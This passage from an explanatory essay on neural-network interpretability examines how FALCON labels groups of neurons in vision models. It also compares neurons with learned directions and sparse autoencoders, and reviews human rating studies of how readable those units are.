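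The figure of 99 is generous, because FALCON gave the same label, "sharks", to three different neurons, for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads, and labelled the neuron for electric rays "spotted creatures". Dropping 14 of the 50 images could also hide a second subject. However, the 89 neurons that FALCON failed to label each had a known category, so that failure is little evidence about whether they can be described.

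The filters protect FALCON from some bad labels. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a ResNet-18, where the original settings left 7 neurons in the second group of layers, 5 in the third and 15 in the fourth. With the filters off, FALCON labelled 50 random neurons in each group, and an image generator drew pictures from the labels. These pictures activated the neurons about as much as random photographs did, with AUCs near 0.5. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did much better in the same layers, so many of the neurons that FALCON's rule excludes have patterns that other methods can at least partly describe. FALCON also scored lower than these two methods on the few neurons that its filters let through.

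### Morels and coral reefs

Many neurons that pass the counting rule are still hard to describe. Neuron 188 is one. Kalibhat and colleagues' main example uses three others from the same DINO network:

| Neurons above the threshold | What the photographs show |
|---|---|
| 763 | fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals |
| 1927 | rockets and morel mushrooms |
| 763 and 1927 | morel textures |
| 763 and 1007 | coral reef patterns |

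Morels have a pitted, honeycomb-like cap, while fly agarics are red with white spots. Neuron 763 appears in both pairs, and the other neuron in each pair determines which of 763's subjects remains. Because the threshold is the same throughout, the morel photographs must also activate 763 when it is considered alone. "Fly agarics and corals" is therefore an incomplete description of 763, though someone who looked at only a few of its top images could easily have missed this.

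FALCON labels a pair of neurons much as it labels a single one. It crops each photograph to the area where the two heat maps overlap, and looks for contrasting images in which both neurons have low activations. The overlap matters because activations in the last layer are averages over the whole picture. Two neurons can therefore both be strongly active when one responds to a laptop's screen and the other to its keyboard, as in one of Kalibhat and colleagues' photographs, even though the pair has no pattern of its own beyond "laptop".

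To find groups automatically, the algorithm goes through the images one at a time:

1. List every neuron that is above the threshold for the image.
2. File the image under that exact list.
3. After the last image, keep the lists that have more than ten images.
4. Calculate the average CLIP similarity of the images under each list, and keep the list if the average is above a second threshold, γ.

The algorithm considers only lists that occur in some image, so it doesn't have to try every possible combination. Each image belongs to one list, so 50,000 images can produce at most 4,545 lists shared by more than ten images. But grouping images by their exact list splits up patterns. A morel image that activates neurons 763, 1927 and a third neuron is grouped separately from one that activates only the first two.

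In the appendix's count, FALCON classed between 182 (SwaV) and 293 (SimCLR) groups of neurons as interpretable in each self-supervised network, and 91 in the supervised network. A large share of these groups have only one or two neurons, and the largest have nine, so the totals don't show how many patterns need more than one neuron. The words FALCON extracted most often were general ones such as "white", "head" and "brown".

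Groups also can't rescue the neurons that fail the counting rule, at least at the same threshold. The images that activate two neurons are a subset of those that activate either one:

|*T*ᵢ ∩ *T*ⱼ| ≤ min(|*T*ᵢ|, |*T*ⱼ|)

If more than ten images strongly activate both neurons in a pair, then more than ten must strongly activate each neuron alone. Joint activation can therefore help with neurons such as 188 and 763, which have plenty of images that activate them strongly but no obvious subject. It can't add any of the roughly 80 percent of neurons that were missing. Kalibhat and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for groups, which would include more neurons. This is reasonable because requiring a second neuron to fire is already a strict condition, but a fair comparison would also lower the threshold for single neurons.

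Kalibhat and colleagues also found evidence for groups by training a linear map to predict the activations of a SimCLR network from those of a MoCo network. For each SimCLR neuron they had labelled, they looked up the MoCo neurons with unusually large weights in the map. The komondor neuron corresponded to MoCo neurons 139 and 417, a pineapple neuron to 139 and 246, and a stair-railing neuron to just one. A pattern with its own neuron in one network can apparently be shared between neurons in another, and neuron 139 seems to contribute to two different patterns. The method did not use CLIP similarity to choose these groups. However, the map uses weights instead of thresholds, so its groups are closer to learned directions than to sets of neurons that fire together, and the paper shows only seven examples.

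### Would any similar photographs do as well?

Much of the coherence in the joint images could come from how the researchers selected them. Images that share strong activations tend to be close together in the network's activation space. The cosine similarity between two scaled activation vectors is the sum of the products of their entries. No entry is negative in a ResNet's last layer, so if two images both exceed α on the same *m* neurons, their similarity is at least *m*α². For a pair of neurons in SimCLR, that is 2 × 0.34², or 0.23, and each further neuron adds at least another 0.12. DINO has a lower threshold, so the minimum for a pair is only 0.04, which doesn't guarantee that the images are close. But DINO's training brings different crops of the same photograph together, and as a result similar photographs usually end up near each other. Someone who picked one photograph of a morel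 and took its closest neighbours in the layer might get an equally clear set without considering any particular neuron.

The algorithm also keeps a group only if its images are similar according to CLIP. The captions come from CLIP too, so groups selected this way can be expected to get high-scoring words. The published code makes the filter slightly easier for small groups to pass, because its average includes each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1. With the γ of 0.8 that Kopf and colleagues report, a group of 11 images needs an average similarity of 0.78 between different images, while a group of 50 needs almost 0.80.

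A layer with 2,048 neurons has 2,096,128 pairs and about 1.4 billion triples, so a researcher can find striking examples even if most pairs are unremarkable. But two unrelated neurons with 50 strong images each would share only 50 × 50 / 50,000 = 0.05 images on average, so two neurons that share more than ten almost certainly respond to something in common. They may both respond to a whole ImageNet category, since ImageNet has separate categories for coral reefs and for several kinds of fungus. Two such neurons could easily have more than ten images in common.

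Three controls would help to separate the effect of the neurons from the effect of the selection:

| Control set | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| One photograph from the group and its nearest neighbours in the layer | Do the two neurons matter, or would any close photographs look as coherent? |
| Photographs that score high on 763 and on a random direction | Is 1927 a better partner than an arbitrary combination of neurons? |
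| The highest images for 763 alone, as many as the pair has | Does the pair look clearer only because its set is smaller? |

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports any of these. The random directions would be a serious test, because *Feature Visualization* (2017) found that they often seem interpretable too, though less often than single neurons.

Kalibhat and colleagues ran three studies with human participants, but as described, all three tested labels for single neurons. In the first, people saw a neuron's cropped top images, its contrasting images and FALCON's six best words, and marked the words that didn't fit. Three people judged each of about 600 words and agreed 79 percent of the time on average. They accepted 84 percent of all the words and 95 percent of the top-ranked ones. The paper also reports a recall of about 85 percent for the first five words. This is only slightly above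 the 83 percent or so that any five of the six words would average, because only FALCON's own six words could count as correct.

In the second study, people chose which of three methods best described 115 neurons. They chose FALCON 86.4 percent of the time, MILAN (a model trained to write descriptions of image regions) 13.5 percent, and Network Dissection 0.1 percent. The comparison favoured FALCON because people had to pick the words that fit the top images but not the contrasting ones, which is what FALCON's last step aims for. In the third study, which covered 91 neurons, people preferred FALCON with LAION captions 58 percent of the time and FALCON with captions written by the model BLIP-2 42 percent of the time.

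The claim that groups are clearer than single neurons therefore rests on the researchers' own inspection and on CLIP's similarity scores. An inexpensive test would be to have raters view images for single neurons, pairs and the three kinds of control set in random order, write a description of each set, and use it to pick out new images that belong to the same set.

### A cap on a stalk

Mushrooms and water towers have a similar outline, a wide cap on a narrow stalk. Neuron 188 may detect this outline, a possibility Kalibhat and colleagues don't discuss. If it does, it has only one meaning, and a second neuron would narrow that general shape to a particular object rather than separate two meanings.

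Joint activation alone can't show whether a neuron responds to several separate things or to a feature they share. Suppose that neuron 188 responds separately to mushrooms and to water towers, and that a second neuron responds to water towers and fire engines. The photographs that activate both show water towers. They would also show water towers if 188 responded to any cap on a stalk and the second neuron responded to large painted metal objects.

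The morel example can be explained in a similar way. Fly agarics, corals and morels all have spotted, bumpy or pitted surfaces, and rockets and morels are both upright and narrow towards the top. If one neuron responds to rough or dotted textures and another to tapering upright shapes, both would fire for morels. Such resemblances are easy to find after seeing the pictures, so these explanations are only hypotheses.

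A better test would use other objects with the same outline. If 188 detects a cap on a stalk, it should respond to a parasol, a table lamp and a golf ball on a tee, and its activation should fall if researchers remove only the stalk from a picture of a mushroom. If it responds separately to mushrooms and water towers, it should mostly ignore the lamp and might respond to the cap alone. ImageNet has only some of these objects, and few of its photographs show them from a suitable angle, so researchers would probably have to generate pictures.

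The label "water tower" would be correct for the pair whether or not the outline explains neuron 188's activations. If it does, 188 was understandable by itself and the difficulty was finding the right words, as Cammarata argues for the cat and car neuron. If it doesn't, 188 is a better example of a neuron that can be understood only alongside another.

### Images made for two neurons

Joint activation in photographs depends on what the probe set contains. *Feature Visualization* avoids this by synthesising an image that activates two neurons together, and the result often blends their patterns, like the black-and-white mosaic. The article also moves gradually from one neuron to the other by maximising

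(1 − *t*) × *a*(*x*) + *t* × *b*(*x*)

where *a* and *b* are the activations of the two neurons for image *x*, and *t* rises from 0 to 1. In an example from Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization*, the first neuron seems to detect artistic patterns and the second lizard eyes. Over six images, colourful swirls turn into detailed eyes.

The transition is smooth partly because the researchers added a term that favors similar activations across the images in earlier layers, and built the images partly from shared components so that objects would line up. The series shows that intermediate images are possible, but not that the network treats the two patterns as related.

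A high weighted sum also doesn't require both neurons to be active. With equal weights, an image with activations of 10 and 0 scores higher than one with 5 and 4, although only the second activates both neurons. Maximising the lower of the two activations would come closer to capturing joint activation, since the first image would then score 0 and the second 4. Even so, a synthesised image can combine patterns that never occur together in photographs, or place patterns side by side without blending them. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) raises general doubts about the reliability of feature visualizations that apply here too.

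The method would still be useful for neuron 188. Researchers could make one image for 188 alone and another for 188 with a partner. If the first shows a plain cap on a stalk and the second adds a tower's metal surface, the partner probably narrows the shape that 188 detects. If varied images for 188 alone show gills in some and steel struts in others, that would suggest 188 responds to a mixture of features. But studying pairs may not be enough. The 2017 article warns that interpolation shows how a few directions interact, while hundreds interact in a real network, and that researchers had almost no idea how to choose the meaningful ones.

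### Joint activation as a test for known categories

FALCON starts with neurons and searches for what their shared images have in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, instead start with a category and measure how well a set of neurons picks it out, so they can count the images the set misses. Their experiments use the units of sparse autoencoders, including some trained on the output of DINOv3, a newer self-supervised image model. Their definitions also apply to a network's own neurons, but they didn't test those.

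Their theory explains when a second neuron should help. A neuron with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of its inputs, so one neuron is enough if a boundary can separate a category from everything else. If other categories surround it, several neurons can enclose it, each excluding a different neighbour. Even this fails if images from another category lie in the middle of the target category, because an area enclosed by flat boundaries can't have a hole.

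Zhang and colleagues measure success with the F1-score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a neuron is active for every image of a category, but only 30 percent of the images that activate it belong to that category, its F1 is 0.46. If requiring a second neuron to be active as well raises precision to 80 percent and lowers recall to 75 percent, the F1 rises to 0.77. Adding a neuron typically raises precision and lowers recall. The added requirement can only remove images, and it may remove some that belong to the category along with those that don't.

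For each category, Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual F1 scores, then required the top two, three, and so on up to 20 to be active together. In artificial data with a surrounded category, using seven neurons raised F1 from 0.405 to 0.887. In photographs of tench, a kind of fish, using five raised it from 0.446 to 0.768. In autoencoders with few active neurons per image, adding neurons usually lowered F1 because each neuron covered a different part of the category and these parts overlapped too little.

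These gains are firmer evidence than FALCON's examples, because the categories were fixed in advance and the scores account for missed images. But they don't show that joint activation always describes a category better than a single neuron does. With ReLU autoencoders, several neurons together gave the best score for 13 of 15 categories (ten of photographs and five of written reviews). When Zhang and colleagues also considered Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the *k* highest activations for each input, a single Top-K neuron gave the best score for 12 of the 15. Competition with other neurons affects when a Top-K neuron is active, so it can identify a category that would otherwise require several neurons.

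How many neurons it takes to identify a category can also depend on the training run. In the artificial data, one neuron identified an easy category perfectly in some autoencoders. In another, the best single neuron scored only 0.475, and it took three to reach 0.996. So even if a pair of neurons describes water towers better than neuron 188 does, another training run might produce one neuron that describes them well by itself, as SimCLR did for komondors.

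Zhang and colleagues also left one category out of training and found that combinations of neurons learned from the other categories could still partly detect it. A neuron that seems to respond to a mix of familiar objects may therefore detect a reusable part. For example, a neuron for "cap on a stalk" could help detect lamps and parasols as well as mushrooms. Whether a network uses such a combination depends on whether a later neuron's weights and bias make it respond only when both parts are present. Neurons 188, 763 and 1927 are in the last layer, so testing this for them means examining a classifier trained on that layer's output.

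## Concepts as weighted combinations of neurons

A classifier trained on a layer's output multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds the results. The weights define a direction in the layer's activation space. Using this weighted sum can give a different result for the same picture than checking whether two neurons have both passed a threshold.

Suppose one neuron responds to round things and another to red things. The joint-activation rule requires each neuron's activation to exceed 3. The direction gives each neuron a weight of 1 and counts as active when the sum of the two activations exceeds 8.

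| Picture | Round neuron | Red neuron | Both above 3? | Sum | Sum above 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ripe tomato | 6 | 5 | yes | 11 | yes |
| full moon | 9 | 0 | no | 9 | yes |
| small, faded cherry | 4 | 3.5 | yes | 7.5 | no |
| red brick wall | 0 | 6 | no | 6 | no |

The moon's roundness alone is enough to put its sum over the threshold, while the cherry is both round and red, but too weakly for its sum to reach it. A direction can also subtract one activation from another. Round minus red gives 9 for the moon and 1 for the tomato, so it can express "round but not red", which no joint-activation rule can.

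A weighted sum can work like a logical "and" if the activations have an upper limit. If neither of two neurons ever exceeded 7, their sum could reach 8 only for pictures that activated both. A later neuron with a suitable bias can therefore respond to the combination, even though it only adds its inputs.

### Whether the neurons' own axes are special

A layer has infinitely many directions, and each neuron is just one of them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether the neurons are easier to read than the rest. They ran pictures that the network hadn't trained on through it and selected those with the highest values of

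⟨φ(*x*), *e*ᵢ⟩ for neuron *i*, and ⟨φ(*x*), *v*⟩ for a random direction *v*

Here φ(*x*) is the activation vector for picture *x*, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The vector *e*ᵢ has a 1 for neuron *i* and 0 everywhere else. In a network for handwritten digits, one neuron picked out digits with a straight diagonal stroke, and one random combination of neurons picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with ImageNet photographs. The researchers concluded that random combinations were as meaningful as single neurons.

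Szegedy and colleagues judged this by eye, from a few rows of images. The images with the highest values along any direction lie at the same edge of the activation space, so we should expect some resemblance among them. The researchers also noted that such images don't explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the axes defined by the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For example, rotating the axes of two neurons *a* and *b* by 45 degrees would replace them with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2. This loses no information, because the next layer could rotate the values back, and the network would classify exactly as before. They then compared each axis with the labelled regions in their photographs and counted how many different concepts had a match with an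 IoU above 0.04.

A full rotation lowered the count by 80 percent. Partial rotations lowered it less, and the drop grew with the size of the rotation. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also found a significant drop in a second network. For each of five concepts, it compared the best single neuron with the best rotated direction, and the neuron was usually the better match.

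The two results conflict less than they seem to. The images that most activate a random direction can share a lower-left loop even when the regions where it is active match no label in the dataset. Network Dissection would miss such a pattern, and it counts several detectors of the same concept only once. *Feature Visualization* reported a result between the two, finding that random directions were often interpretable but less often than neurons. The rotation test is the stronger evidence because it applied one fixed rule to every axis. But it shows only that neurons do better than random directions, and a random direction in a layer of 256 neurons mixes nearly all of them. A few well-chosen directions could still do better than the neurons.

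ReLU gives training a reason to favour the neuron axes. In the earlier example in which cats and cars shared two neurons, later layers could separate them perfectly. With a ReLU on each neuron, they no longer can:

| In the picture | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| car | 0.7, −0.7 | 0.7, 0 |
| cat and car | 1.4, 0 | 1.4, 0 |
| car at twice the strength | 1.4, −1.4 | 1.4, 0 |

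The last two rows are identical, so later layers can't distinguish them. If the cat and the car each had its own neuron, ReLU would leave both signals intact. More generally, activations after ReLU are never negative, and two directions without negative weights are at right angles only if they share no neurons. Features that must not interfere therefore need separate neurons.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) extended this argument in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Three neurons have eight possible combinations of positive and negative values. In three of these, ReLU leaves only one neuron active by setting the negative values to zero. That neuron has to represent the picture alone, so they predicted that neurons that are often active by themselves would be easier to interpret. In their data, neurons whose activity rose and fell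 with the rest of the layer did tend to be harder to interpret, but this correlation doesn't show that ReLU was the cause.

### Directions learned from labels

The oldest way to find a better direction is to choose a concept first. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used photographs with labelled regions, as Network Dissection does, but learned a weight for every neuron so that the weighted combination represents the concept. According to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023), a second version of the method allows only a few nonzero weights, and Fong and Vedaldi recommended 16 neurons for explaining objects. Sixteen neurons are a small part of a layer, which fits the idea that small groups of neurons, rather than single ones, encode many objects.

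A better fit isn't enough to establish this. On the pictures used to choose the weights, the best weighted sum can't do worse than the best neuron, because one possible sum gives that neuron weight 1 and the others 0. The two should therefore be compared on new pictures. Even then, a good fit shows only that the layer contains the information, and later neurons may never use that combination. For example, a weighted sum might fit the concept "striped sofa" well in a network that treats stripes and sofas separately.

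### Directions from clusters of pictures

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) describe a method that starts from a single neuron and needs no labels. They applied it to a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. The method takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly and groups those with similar activation vectors across the whole layer. It drops outliers and groups of fewer than five images, then averages the activation vectors in each remaining group and scales each average to length 1 to give a direction.

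Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and three images with a net-like pattern. The method discarded the net images as outliers and found one direction for apples and one for sports. Feature visualization of the neuron produced nothing recognisable, but the apple direction produced round shapes with a dip for the stem, and the sports direction produced large green areas like playing fields. However, only 52 of the 100 images that activated the neuron most strongly remained after the method removed outliers, so the two directions describe about half of even its strongest responses.

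Eight people tested directions from the first eight neurons in the layer. They picked out the image that didn't belong every time, and agreed with the proposed labels in 97 percent of cases. The task was easy because the odd image often came from another group belonging to the same neuron, and these groups can look as different as apples and football pitches.

Klindt and colleagues clustered the pictures for an entire layer and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. To score a direction automatically, they averaged the similarity between its top five images using LPIPS, which compares how other vision networks respond to them. The scores matched people's answers in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment reasonably well, but only in early layers. Klindt and colleagues therefore focused on an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories.

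The cluster directions scored higher than both the layer's 256 neurons and directions from a sparse autoencoder. Clustering has a built-in advantage on this test because it groups similar pictures, and the score is higher when pictures are more similar. The gain was largest when the researchers judged similarity by colour and smallest when they judged it by category.

They also added the activations of every possible pair of neurons. For most pairs, the top images for the sum were less coherent than those for the better neuron alone. But a good fraction of the sums had more coherent images, and neurons that were hard to interpret alone benefited most, which fits FALCON's examples.

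### Sparse autoencoders

In 2023 many researchers turned to learning all of a layer's directions together. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. It used sparse autoencoders to look for better units in a language model, and researchers soon applied the same method to vision models.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, give the basic version, which has two steps:

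*z* = ReLU((*x* − *b*)*W*ₑ + *c*)

*x*′ = *zW*_d + *b*

The first step turns the activation vector *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which each number is the strength of one learned direction. The second rebuilds the original vector by adding the directions in those amounts. The rows of *W*_d are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and the biases *b* and *c* to reduce

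*L* = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the entries of *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty per unit of strength.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three directions, *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions each correspond to a single neuron. Let λ be 0.1.

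| Activations | Decomposition | Squared error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 3*d*₁ + 4*d*₂ | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 3, 4 | 5*d*₃ | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4, 4 | 4*d*₁ + 4*d*₂ | 0 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 4, 4 | 5*d*₃ | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 4, 4 | 5*d*₃ + *d*₁ | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |

Describing the first picture with one direction incurs a smaller penalty than describing it with two neurons. The second picture needs *d*₃ plus a little of *d*₁. The penalty also makes strengths slightly too low. The best value for *d*₃ in the first picture is 4.95, because the lower strength reduces the penalty by more than it adds in error. Top-K autoencoders avoid this problem because they don't need the penalty.

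The example also shows a weakness of the autoencoder. Suppose the first neuron detects stripes and the second detects orange fur, and tigers activate them at about 3 and 4. The autoencoder will tend to learn a "tiger" direction because its loss rewards a compact description of the activations and tigers are common enough for that direction to help. But the network may not represent tigers as a single concept, and its later layers may use stripes and orange fur separately.

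### What people recognise in neurons and directions

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison with human participants. Its March 2026 revision reports three online experiments with 481 recruits, of whom 392 completed the task and passed the attention checks. The task was nearly the same as Zimmermann and colleagues'. Participants used nine strongly and nine weakly activating pictures as references to choose between two new ones.

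The experiments covered 80 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16, an older convolutional network, spread over many layers. Each neuron had a partner direction, which the researchers found as follows:

1. They took the neuron's 300 top images.
2. They used a method called CRAFT to describe the whole layer's activations for those images with ten directions.
3. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

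CRAFT approximates the table of activations *A* as *ZD*ᵀ, where *D* holds the directions, *Z* holds their strengths, and neither contains negative numbers. Colin and colleagues chose it over a sparse autoencoder because activations after ReLU are never negative, while an autoencoder can learn directions that no picture could produce.

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes answer correctly without recognising the pattern. For example, if all the weakly activating pictures showed monkeys, participants could simply pick the picture without a monkey. In the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore took the weakly activating pictures from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories where that wasn't possible.

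| Experiment | Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, original task | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions outperformed neurons each time. In ResNet-50, the gap nearly doubled once categories no longer revealed the answer. Assuming people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they could tell for about 52 percent of pairs with neurons and 70 percent with directions in the second experiment. After reviewing the trials, the researchers thought their control had worked only partly.

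The advantage of directions over neurons was largest in the deeper layers. Accuracy with directions rose with depth in both networks (correlations of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16). For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference is fairly clear in ResNet-50, but VGG16's neurons may also have become somewhat easier to interpret with depth.

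The directions also seem to influence the network's decisions. Colin and colleagues estimated how much a small change in each direction or neuron would affect those decisions. Directions and neurons had similar influence in ResNet-50, and directions had slightly more in VGG16.

ResNet-50 and VGG16 looked about equally easy to read when the units were neurons, but ResNet-50 looked easier when the units were directions. The researchers suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition, because its directions spread over more neurons. Their measure of this spread runs from 0, for equal weights on every neuron, to 1, for a single neuron, and averaged 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction with equal weights on 100 neurons and zero on the rest would score 0.40. However, a widely spread direction isn't by itself evidence of superposition, because each direction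 came from pictures that already had a strong activation in common, and similar pictures tend to share many active neurons.

People may also find directions easier to interpret partly because a direction can cover less than the neuron it represents. If a neuron responds to both apples and sports fields, its nine pictures may show both, while the direction chosen to represent it covers only the larger group. A stricter test would determine how many directions it takes to explain everything that activates the neuron, and whether people can interpret all of them. The experiment also used only strong activations, with reference pictures drawn from the top 150.

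### Sparse autoencoders on newer vision models

Most recent work has moved from convolutional networks to vision transformers and to autoencoders that cover a whole layer. For example, in a 2025 comparison by Kim and colleagues, raters found autoencoder directions easier to interpret than entries of the residual stream.

Other researchers now ask people to do more than choose between two pictures. In the tests described in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people see a synthesised image, photographs and heat maps for a feature of DINOv3. They then either click where they expect the feature to appear in a new photograph or describe the feature in their own words. Clicking the right place by accident is harder than choosing the right picture by accident, because recognising that a photograph contains a dog doesn't help if the feature is the collar.

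In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) ran a user study to check an automatic score. To compute the score, they divide each image into a grid of 16 squares and have a model caption each square. A language model reads the captions and activations for five top-activating images and infers what activates the direction. It then predicts the activation of each square in ten more images, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

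Sixteen people did the same task for two directions, one for branches and one for water. Most identified both concepts but found it harder to predict the activations. Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Human and automatic results correlated at 0.62 over the 14 images that could be scored (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is modest support for the automatic score, given so few images and only two directions. The survey didn't cover neurons, so it can't show whether directions are easier to interpret.

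The automatic scores were low, with averages from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, although every autoencoder reconstructed the activations well. The captions lose detail, which may partly explain the low scores. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the usual measures of a good dictionary mostly didn't agree with this score or with one another. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still have directions that are hard to describe.

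One of those measures, the monosemanticity score, is the average similarity of the inputs that activate a direction. Liao and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles both images and text. At layer 15, the score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. They attribute the lower image score to the way autoencoders treat image patches as separate units, like words in a text, although a single object usually covers many patches. For example, a direction for a park bench also responded to the grass.

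One remedy is to group neighbouring patches that the model's attention connects, and to penalise directions that cover only scattered parts of a group. At layer 15, this raised the overlap between a direction's active patches and the matching region of the picture from 0.516 to 0.594, which suggests that some of the scatter came from the autoencoder rather than the model.

However, the gap between 0.492 and 0.869 is hard to interpret because the score depends on a separate model, the encoder, to judge which inputs are similar. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average similarity between pictures in general and got 0.52 with CLIP but 0.07 with DINOv3. A score of 0.49 would therefore be unremarkable with CLIP but impressive with DINOv3. To compare images with text, we'd need to know the scores for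 random pairs of each.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a measure that doesn't use the encoder. It calculates the similarity of two pictures by dividing the number of directions active in both by the number active in either. A DINOv3 direction that responded to a mix of animals, textures, boats and food scored 0.05, while a direction that mixed islands with musical instruments scored 0.12. The older score ranked the two in the opposite order. The new measure is limited because it evaluates each direction using the others in the same dictionary, which may be just as muddled.

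### Three objections

Sparse autoencoders can produce readable directions even from untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the models' activations, and had another model describe the directions and test the descriptions. In many settings the scores were close to those for the trained models, especially with larger models. Scores dropped to near chance when the researchers fed in fresh noise for every word. The readable structure must therefore have come largely from the text, and the random network passed it on.

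Klindt and colleagues found that directions obtained by clustering a vision network's activations were easier to interpret than single neurons, even when the network was untrained. Similar images produce similar activations whatever the weights are, so clustering the activations groups similar images together.

The readable directions in untrained networks seem to differ in kind from those in trained ones. In Heap and colleagues' random models, directions tended to respond to one or a few particular words. Directions became more complex in later layers only in the trained models. In the vision experiment, colour best predicted the activations before training, and category did afterwards. Still, a high readability score alone isn't evidence of something learned. Colin and colleagues tested only trained networks, so some of the advantage they measured might exist without training, although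 the increase with depth would be harder to explain that way.

A second objection is that the number of concepts a method finds depends on its settings. O'Mahony and colleagues' neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes. With one threshold, their method found separate directions for scuba divers and for other underwater scenes such as coral, but with a higher threshold it found a single direction for both. Autoencoders have the same problem with dictionary size, which researchers choose. A larger dictionary has room to divide "underwater" further, so the number of entries can't be taken as the number of concepts in the network.

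The number of clusters needn't affect how readable each direction is. In the early layer that Klindt and colleagues tested, 128, 256 and 512 clusters scored about the same. Broad and narrow directions can both be correct, just as "dog" and "poodle" can both describe the same animal. O'Mahony and colleagues present the adjustable threshold as an advantage because it lets the user choose the level of detail. To find out which level the network uses, someone would have to remove the diver direction and see whether the network gets worse only at recognising divers.

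Cammarata's objection is more fundamental. According to 高, Cammarata found that autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the neurons they were supposed to untangle. 高 concludes that many "disentangled" features may be artifacts of the autoencoder. The tiger example shows how such artifacts can arise, although a tiger direction would respond more narrowly than the neurons it combines.

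A broad direction, such as one for animals, can be easier to describe than a neuron that responds to both apples and sports fields, even though it responds to more pictures. Broad directions are a problem if their weaker responses are unrelated to their label, and the top images wouldn't reveal this. Cammarata's finding and Colin and colleagues' could therefore both be right, since the human experiments tested strong activations of directions found with CRAFT. The networks may also matter. If a redesigned network already has readable neurons, an autoencoder has little to untangle and can only regroup them. Settling the disagreement would require the same people to judge neurons and autoencoder directions from the same layer, at both moderate and high activations.

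### Concepts that need several dimensions

All these methods assume that one direction is enough for one concept. A direction gives a single number, which can say how strongly something is present but not which version of it. The orientation of a curve shows the difficulty. A layer could represent a curve at angle θ with two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ):

| Curve | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
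| 0°, full strength | 1 | 0 |
| 45°, full strength | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90°, full strength | 0 | 1 |
| 0°, strength 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

The first number alone can't distinguish a curve at 45 degrees from a weaker one at 0 degrees. With both numbers, the length of the vector gives the strength and its angle gives the orientation. A sparse autoencoder has to cover the circle with many directions, each for a narrow range of angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found directions of this kind that filled gaps between InceptionV1's curve neurons. A circle has no natural number of pieces, so a larger dictionary can always divide it more finely.

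Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single directions with blocks of several. In their block-sparse featurizers, the reconstruction is

*x*′ = Σ *z*_g*D*_g, summed over the active blocks *g*

where *D*_g holds the directions in a block and *z*_g has one number for each. In two of their three versions, the method calculates the length of *z*_g for every block and keeps only the *k* longest. Only a few blocks can be active, but the numbers within an active block are free to vary, and they may be negative. The length tells a reader how strongly the concept is present, and the individual numbers tell which variety of it.

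The researchers first tested the method on synthetic data made by adding circles, spheres and other known shapes. Their blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variation in each shape, while a Top-K autoencoder recovered about 53 percent because it broke the shapes into pieces. The researchers built the data to fit the assumption behind blocks, so the result shows that the method works when that assumption is true.

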